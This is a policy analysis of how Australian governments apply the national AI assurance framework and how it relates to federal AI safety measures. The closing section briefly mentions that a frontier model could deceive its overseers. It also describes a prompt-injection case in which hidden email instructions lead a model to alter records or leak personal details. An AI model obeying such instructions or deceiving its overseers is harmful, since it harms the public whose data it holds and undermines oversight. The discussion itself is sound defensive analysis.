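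The state's Information and Privacy Commission made a more modest request, encouraging agencies to consider how the framework supports their existing privacy and transparency duties. In particular, it encouraged them to consider describing their use of AI and automated decision-making in their Agency Information Guides. The suggestion was practical because state freedom of information law already requires agencies to have these guides, but describing AI use in them was optional.

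### Victoria and Queensland

Victoria has relied on guidance. The Victorian Government Solicitor's Office advised public bodies to compare their current and planned AI uses with the national framework, and to check that suppliers could assure them that an AI service met their legal obligations. The office thought the framework would help make an organisation's approach "defensible", so the framework may have some influence in a dispute even without legal force.

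Queensland's own instrument is an administrative guideline on generative AI, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). Generative AI produces text, images or other content, so the guideline may not cover a model that scores or ranks people. Such a model could do more damage than a chatbot that drafts letters.

Queensland went further and published both an AI governance policy and a risk assessment method, the Foundational Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment framework, in 2024. The *Artificial intelligence governance policy* requires agencies to base their AI governance on ISO 38507, one of three standards that the national framework only recommends "where practical". The policy refers agencies to the national framework for further information on evaluating AI. But the Queensland Audit Office points out that it requires them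 to evaluate systems only for transparency and accountability, not against all eight ethics principles.

The auditors examined the policies that the state's customer services department had issued for the whole public sector. They also examined how the Department of Transport and Main Roads, working with the Queensland Revenue Office, managed the ethical risks of two AI systems. One of these systems uses roadside cameras to detect drivers using phones or not wearing seatbelts.

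The transport department had not done the full ethical risk assessment of the cameras that state policy required, iTnews reported in *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The auditors concluded that the department did not know whether it had identified and managed all the ethical risks. They also found that it had controls for accuracy, privacy, contracts and the fair handling of fines, and that the camera program was older than the policy. The department replied that it was building a framework to give it a central view of its AI systems over the next 12 months, and that it intended to start using the state's risk assessment method by the end of 2025. A parliamentary committee questioned the auditors in public five weeks after they tabled their report, according to the transcript of the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025).

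New South Wales also uses AI to enforce seatbelt laws. Its transport agency began automated enforcement in July 2024, and the project was among the first to go to the AI Review Committee. According to the Audit Office of NSW, the AI only filters the photographs. At least three people review each potential offence before Revenue NSW issues a fine, and drivers can ask for a review or go to court. Parliament had changed the law in 2023, and the agency worked with the privacy commissioner on privacy controls.

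The two states used similar technology for the same purpose, but the New South Wales agency worked through the ethical risks before it started, while the Queensland agency had not done so in full even after its government required it. Timing explains much of this difference, which is a reason for every government to set a deadline for assessing older systems. The comparison does not show that Queensland drivers were worse off, because Queensland had many of the same kinds of control and the New South Wales account has no figures on how often the cameras or the reviewers make mistakes.

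### The other five governments

Western Australia has the most developed rules of the remaining five. The WA Government's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) credits content to New South Wales and the federal industry department. Agencies must apply the accompanying assurance framework to existing and planned projects, according to iTnews' *WA agencies made to check AI and automated decision tools' risks*. They send their self-assessments to a central office, which keeps a register for the whole state government.

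South Australia has a guideline on generative AI and large language models that applies to all agencies and to suppliers who use government resources, according to the Audit Office of South Australia's *Using artificial intelligence* (2025). Tasmania has issued guidance with recommendations. One aim of the ACT Government's *DRAFT ACT AI Policy and Assurance Framework* is to align with national commitments and other jurisdictions.

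| Government | Instrument | Date | Force | Cites the national framework? | Public register of AI uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | AI policy and assurance framework | Policy March 2024, updated June 2025; assessment form version 2.0, April 2025 | Mandatory | Not in the assessment form; not established for the policy | Government register exists; public access not established |
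| South Australia | Guideline on generative AI and large language models | In place by September 2025 | Applies to all agencies; how far it binds them not established | Not established | Not established |
| Tasmania | Guidance on AI | In place by September 2025 | Advisory | Not established | Not established |
| Australian Capital Territory | Draft AI policy and assurance framework | 2024 | Draft; final version not established | Yes, in the draft | Not established |
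| Northern Territory | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The gaps are a problem for a framework meant to build public trust. A resident of Darwin, where ministers endorsed the framework, would struggle to find out what rules apply to the Northern Territory government's AI.

### One chatbot under three sets of rules

The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services. Suppose it costs $500,000 and stores all its data in Australia.

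In New South Wales, the chatbot is high-risk because it could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice people receive. The agency must carry out a privacy impact assessment, cyber security and legal reviews, and accessibility checks. It must also refer the chatbot to the review committee.

In Western Australia, the outcome depends on how well the project team thinks its safeguards will work. Under the form published by the WA Government (2025), the team rates the risks that remain after safeguards. If it rates them all as low, and the chatbot does not fall into a high-risk category on the form, the agency manages the risks itself. An executive approves the assessment and the central office adds it to the register. If the team rated any risk as medium, the state's AI Advisory Board would review the chatbot, but the agency could continue the project during the review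 and would not have to take the board's advice.

The federal policy would cover the chatbot because the public uses it directly. An official would rate its risks before any new safeguards were added, as in New South Wales, but the chatbot would not go to an outside committee even if the rating were high.

The agency might therefore have to submit the chatbot to independent experts in Sydney but could approve it itself in Perth. The Western Australian approach is defensible, since a small board cannot review everything and a well-protected system needs less attention. But it relies on teams to judge risks and safeguards together, which officials in the federal pilot found hard.

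The rules also differ in what they cover. Western Australia's form applies to automated decision-making as well as AI. It could therefore cover some fixed-rule systems that New South Wales now leaves out, which makes Western Australia better prepared in this respect for another scheme like Robodebt.

### Whether the framework made governments more consistent

Much of the similarity between the states comes from copying New South Wales, and some of it predates the national framework. The New South Wales assessment, the baseline for the national framework, dates from 2022, and Western Australia's policy from March 2024.

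The framework's influence is easier to see in later documents. New South Wales says it redesigned its assessment partly to align with the framework and partly because of the European Union's AI Act. It adopted the eight principles in 2026, also with the aim of national alignment. Queensland cites the framework, and the Australian Capital Territory's draft links to it. None of this shows that the framework led a state or territory to write rules it would not have written anyway. It most plausibly had that effect on the Australian Capital Territory's draft, since national alignment was one of the draft's stated purposes.

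Governments now use many of the same terms, and several have accountable officials and review boards. This helps suppliers that sell to more than one government, but it falls well short of the consistency Katy Gallagher wanted for people moving between states.

The ministers have done little in public to close the gap. At Darwin they committed to "continued collaboration" on AI assurance. In February 2025 the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting agreed to look for opportunities to collaborate on emerging technologies. The communiqués from that meeting and those in August 2025, February 2026 and September 2026 contain neither a report on how governments have applied the framework nor a shared register.

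The same ministers follow up other agreements much more closely. In September 2026 the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting began a five-year review of the national data-sharing agreement and arranged to receive a review of its work program by the end of the year. In February 2026 the meeting decided that each government could choose when to introduce digital credentials such as driver licences but would have to follow agreed technical standards. A similar arrangement for AI could let each government keep its own assessment process while using common risk categories and publishing results in a common format.

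## How it relates to Australia's wider AI safety policy

When ministers endorsed the national framework in June 2024, the federal government was also preparing binding rules for high-risk AI across the economy, and governments were meant to set an example in the meantime. The federal government proposed ten mandatory guardrails that September but never legislated them, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies mainly on existing law. In 2026 it turned to data centres and AI training, on which it intends to legislate early in 2027. The framework is still an agreement without legal force, though a new disclosure duty under the Privacy Act, which starts on 10 December 2026, overlaps with one part of it.

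### Government as an example to others

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI in June 2023, according to Campbell (2024) in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*. The paper received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. The department reported that existing rules did not fully address the risks of AI. Submitters wanted further guardrails for high-risk uses and for unforeseen risks from "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

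The government published an interim response on AI regulation on 17 January 2024. It chose not to legislate immediately, as OECD's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2025) notes. But the law firm Mallesons, in *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, interpreted the response as a decision to regulate, with only the form of the law left open. A temporary expert group then advised officials on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, while low-risk uses would continue "largely unimpeded".

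The national framework's wider role came from this response. The text published by the Australian Government calls government's role as an exemplar "a crucial element of this agenda", and the ministers committed to being exemplars. Ed Husic, then the federal industry minister, said in the joint release by Gallagher and colleagues that the framework was part of the federal approach to safe and responsible AI.

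The framework does not require governments to publish their assessments or registers, so a bank or hospital company that wanted to follow governments' example would have found little to copy. Companies' main reason to follow it would have been the law that was supposed to come next.

In September 2024 the industry department reported an "overwhelming view" among submitters that voluntary compliance with the AI Ethics Principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings. Yet three months earlier, nine governments had built their own framework on those principles, with no sanction for ignoring it. Governments already answer to administrative law, auditors and parliaments in ways that companies do not, which could justify leaving the framework voluntary, but those checks did not prevent Robodebt.

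### The ten guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), set out ten duties for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. An organisation would decide whether a use was high-risk by considering how severe and widespread the possible harm might be to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups, and to society as a whole. The government also proposed to apply these duties to every general-purpose model, because nobody can foresee all its uses.

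The paper's definition of a deployer included any organisation that uses AI to provide a service, which seems wide enough to cover government agencies. Its list of high-risk uses in other countries included welfare benefits and policing.

The table sets the guardrails beside the framework's practices on the same subjects, with the number of each in brackets.

| Subject | Proposed legal duty | Framework practice |
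|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test against measurable criteria before release, then monitor (4); certify compliance before deployment and repeat this periodically (10) | Pilot, test, monitor and be ready to switch off (5.2–5.5) |
| Transparency | Tell people about AI-enabled decisions, AI interactions and AI-made content (6); share information with other organisations in the supply chain (8); keep records for authorities (9) | Disclose AI use, keep a register and records, explain outcomes (6.1–6.3) |
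| Accountability | Publish who is responsible and how the organisation will comply (1); manage risks (2); govern data and protect systems (3); let qualified people oversee the system and intervene (5) | Set clear roles, train staff, encourage open talk about risk, avoid overreliance (8.1–8.4) |
| Contestability | Set up an internal process for complaints and challenges (7) | Follow the law on official decisions, explain people's rights and provide timely human review (7.1–7.2) |

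The framework and the proposed guardrails cover nearly the same subjects, but the guardrails would have imposed stricter duties to prove compliance. Under guardrail 4, the developer of a facial recognition system would have had to test its accuracy for different social groups. Under guardrail 10, an organisation would have had to show before deployment that it had met all the guardrails. The framework mentions conformity assessments only as one method that may help with testing. The government had not decided whether developers could assess themselves, so guardrail 10 did not guarantee an independent assessment.

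The framework goes further than the guardrails in some respects. Under it, government agencies should keep a register of AI uses and consider whether they need AI at all (practice 1.1). None of the guardrails includes either step.

Guardrail 8, which would have required developers to give deployers information about a system's training data, limitations and risks, might have helped governments most. Under the framework, agencies have to obtain this information by negotiating contracts. Without the guardrails, the framework depends heavily on these negotiations, which agencies do not seem to handle well. The New South Wales auditor found that only one of ten large agencies had considered AI-specific risks in procurement.

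### The argument over regulating by risk

The Gradient Institute had objected to the approach in the 2023 discussion paper, which sorted AI systems into risk tiers and attached a preset list of controls to each tier. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) argued that a system's level of risk differs from one harm to another. A system might be very likely to discriminate unfairly but very unlikely to spread misinformation. Controls chosen for its overall tier could then fail to stop the discrimination while requiring expensive work on problems the system does not have. McCalman and colleagues also expected AI rules to duplicate industry-specific rules, and developers to avoid the AI rules by altering software until it no longer counted as AI.

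They proposed instead that existing laws, updated where necessary, deal with the risks of using AI for a particular task, and that new law govern the development of frontier models. Developers would have to show that a model posed no danger to public safety before releasing it, much as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe. The institute also wanted an expert body to advise regulators.

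The government argued for a risk-based law as a way to prevent harm. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that AI can cause harm quickly and on a large scale, possibly catastrophically, so compensation through the courts could come too late. Many existing laws apply to the businesses that use AI but not to the developers who train it. Victims may also struggle to prove that a system harmed them when nobody can see how it works. Limiting the duties to high-risk uses would exempt harmless ones, such as planning parcel deliveries.

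The 2024 proposals met part of the objection. Under them, organisations would have considered several kinds of harm separately and chosen safeguards to suit the system. The proposals also covered general-purpose models, after McCalman and colleagues had complained that the 2023 paper did not acknowledge the dangers of frontier models. The worry about duplication was harder to answer, and the department accepted that a new AI law could overlap with existing ones unless it excluded sectors that already had equivalent rules.

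The objection applies less to the national framework, because officials assess each use case on its own facts rather than using preset tiers. It applies slightly more to the federal impact assessment tool, where a high rating triggers the same extra duties whatever the risk is. But those duties mostly concern who oversees the project, so the team can still choose safeguards that fit the risk.

### From new rules to existing law

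The proposals paper offered three ways to make the guardrails binding. The government could add them to existing laws one sector at a time, pass a framework law that other laws would refer to, or pass a single AI Act with an independent regulator. The department warned that the first option was "likely to exacerbate gaps and inconsistencies" in the current system.

By August 2025 the debate had moved towards making fewer new rules for AI. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, said in draft recommendations that officials should look for gaps in existing law before writing new AI rules, according to the Gradient Institute (2025). In its reply, the Gradient Institute (2025) accepted that this could work for traditional technologies and some forms of AI, but thought it failed for advanced AI, which has many uses and develops in ways that are hard to predict.

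The National AI Plan came closer to the commission's view. Its safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, says established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and keeps each regulator responsible for its own field. The government would make targeted changes where it found problems, for example by restricting apps that create fake nude images. Neither the chapter nor the July 2026 safety priorities mention the ten guardrails. The government seems to have set the guardrails aside without replacing them, leaving it with less than even the weakest of its three options, which would have written them into existing laws.

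The national framework is missing from the safety chapter too. The chapter cites the federal AI policy as its example of clear governance for government AI. The 2024 proposals paper also left the framework out of its passages on government as an exemplar, citing the federal policy and the pilot of its assessment tool instead. The omission is still odd in a national plan, especially since the same chapter cites a nationally consistent framework for generative AI in schools, which also reaches beyond federal agencies.

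The plan's main new institution was the AI Safety Institute. Its job is to study "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and how developers build and train it. It is also meant to help regulators respond to "downstream" harms, which affect people once the system is in use. Under the chapter, the institute has testing, research and advisory roles, but no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

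This approach came close to two of the Gradient Institute's 2023 recommendations, using existing law to regulate particular uses of AI and having an expert body support regulators. It left out the other recommendation, binding regulation of frontier model development, which the institute had considered urgent.

According to *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, the AI Safety Institute had begun safety testing of frontier systems by July 2026. It had also started research with CSIRO on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). With the Gradient Institute, it had finished a project on the risks of many AI agents interacting. The ministers did not name the systems tested or give any results.

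### The return to legislation in 2026

On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national rules for large data centres. Operators would have to put as much power into the grid as they use, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). The government also set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to coordinate AI policy and regulation.

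In the same month, ministers listed their AI safety priorities. They planned a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies build in safety and deal with potential harm before it happens. They also planned further privacy reform, work on AI safety in workplaces, possible changes to consumer law, and a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies.

National Cabinet considered the data centre rules on 26 August. According to its communiqué, *Meeting of National Cabinet* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), the federal government will work with the states and territories on consistent mandatory standards for energy, water and land use. The federal government intends to legislate these standards in early 2027, along with conditions for AI training.

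At that meeting the leaders also agreed on a national framework for assessing the risk of family and domestic violence, and gave the states and territories two years to align with it. The AI assurance framework has no such deadline, although the leaders were evidently willing to set one in another field where each government runs its own services.

The prime minister's department (PM&C) followed in September with a consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), which covers large data centres and AI training. It presents the planned standards as a complement to the National AI Plan and the July priorities. According to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026), the proposals would apply to data centres of 30 megawatts or more and set safety conditions, including incident reporting, for training frontier models.

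The training conditions are the closest the government has come to the frontier model rules that the Gradient Institute wanted. They may have limited effect, because they apply to training in Australia, and the industry department noted in 2024 that most highly capable general-purpose models came from overseas. An Australian agency that buys a model trained in California would probably not benefit from them.

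| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Would it apply to governments' own use of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act disclosure duty | Law, starting on 10 December 2026 | Yes, for agencies under the Act |
| Further privacy reform | Draft bill | Probably, for agencies under the Act |
| Digital duty of care | Draft bill | Aimed at companies |
| Automated decision-making framework | In development | Yes, for federal agencies |
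| Standards for large data centres and AI training | Proposed; legislation intended for early 2027 | No, aimed at operators and developers |
| Ten mandatory guardrails | Proposed in 2024, never enacted | Probably would have |
| National framework | Agreement between governments | Yes, but without legal force |

### Automated decisions and the legacy of Robodebt

The two measures closest to the framework's subject are about automation in general. The federal government began work on a consistent legal framework for automated decision-making in government services in response to recommendation 17.1 of the Robodebt royal commission. In 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that the Attorney-General's Department was leading this work and that it would cover systems with and without AI.

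With this wider scope, a law on automated decisions could cover another scheme like Robodebt whether or not its software counts as AI. It could also give legal force to practices 6.3 and 7.2, on explaining outcomes and letting people challenge them.

Whether it will do so is unclear. Nearly two years after the 2024 paper, Rowland and colleagues still listed the framework as something to develop. They promised to "legislate" the digital duty of care but did not use that word for automated decisions. The plan also covers only federal agencies, so it would not help someone whose problem is with a state hospital or police force.

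The Privacy Act duty is further along, with a start date of 10 December 2026. From then, any organisation covered by the Act must disclose in its privacy policy whether software makes, or plays a substantial part in making, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely reports that the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, interprets this duty broadly in its guidance. Having a person review the software's output does not exempt a decision from the duty.

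That reading would close a gap in transparency statements in which agencies promise only that AI does not make final decisions. Under the new duty, an agency would have to disclose software that substantially helps make significant decisions, even if an official signs off on each one. People would still disagree about some cases, such as whether a program that only chooses which benefit claims staff check first "substantially" helps to decide them.

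The duty turns a small part of practice 6.1 into law. The public can learn from a privacy policy that a kind of automated decision exists, but a claimant cannot learn from it whether a program affected her payment or whether anyone tested the program. The Privacy Act also generally does not cover state and territory agencies, which have their own privacy rules, so the duty does little to make the nine governments more consistent.

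### Checking a use and testing a model

Assurance under the national framework and the testing of advanced models deal with different risks. McCalman and colleagues distinguish between the risk of applying AI to a task and the risk that developers create before anyone has chosen a task.

Officials who assess a use case can find problems that testing the model alone would miss, because the problems depend on the agency's data, staff and legal powers. For example, they can discover that a model makes more mistakes about one group of claimants, that the agency has no legal power to use the data, or that staff accept the model's answers without checking.

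Officials are badly placed to find dangerous capabilities in a frontier model. The model might be able to deceive the people overseeing it, or help someone make a chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack, but an agency that uses it to summarise letters would have little reason to look. Specialists can test for such capabilities. If they test before release, the developer can still fix or withhold the model. Testing after release can also find problems, but by then the public has access to the model. Neither kind of test can prove a model safe, because testers can miss a dangerous capability.

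Some risks need both model testing and checks by the agency. Suppose an agency uses a language model to read emails from the public and update case files. Someone could hide instructions in an email telling the model to change a record or reveal another person's details. Model testers can measure how often the model obeys hidden instructions, but only the agency can establish which files the model can alter and whether a person would notice. An official who did not know about the weakness might give the model too much access.

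The AI Safety Institute could supply that knowledge. Its mission, as set out in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' safety chapter, includes sharing technical findings across government and supporting agencies and regulators. But neither that chapter nor the July 2026 priorities requires officials assessing a use case to check what the institute has found about a model before approving its use, or to reassess a system when the institute finds a new weakness. The plan has regulators report gaps in the law to the institute, but it does not ask agencies to report the failures they find in their own systems.
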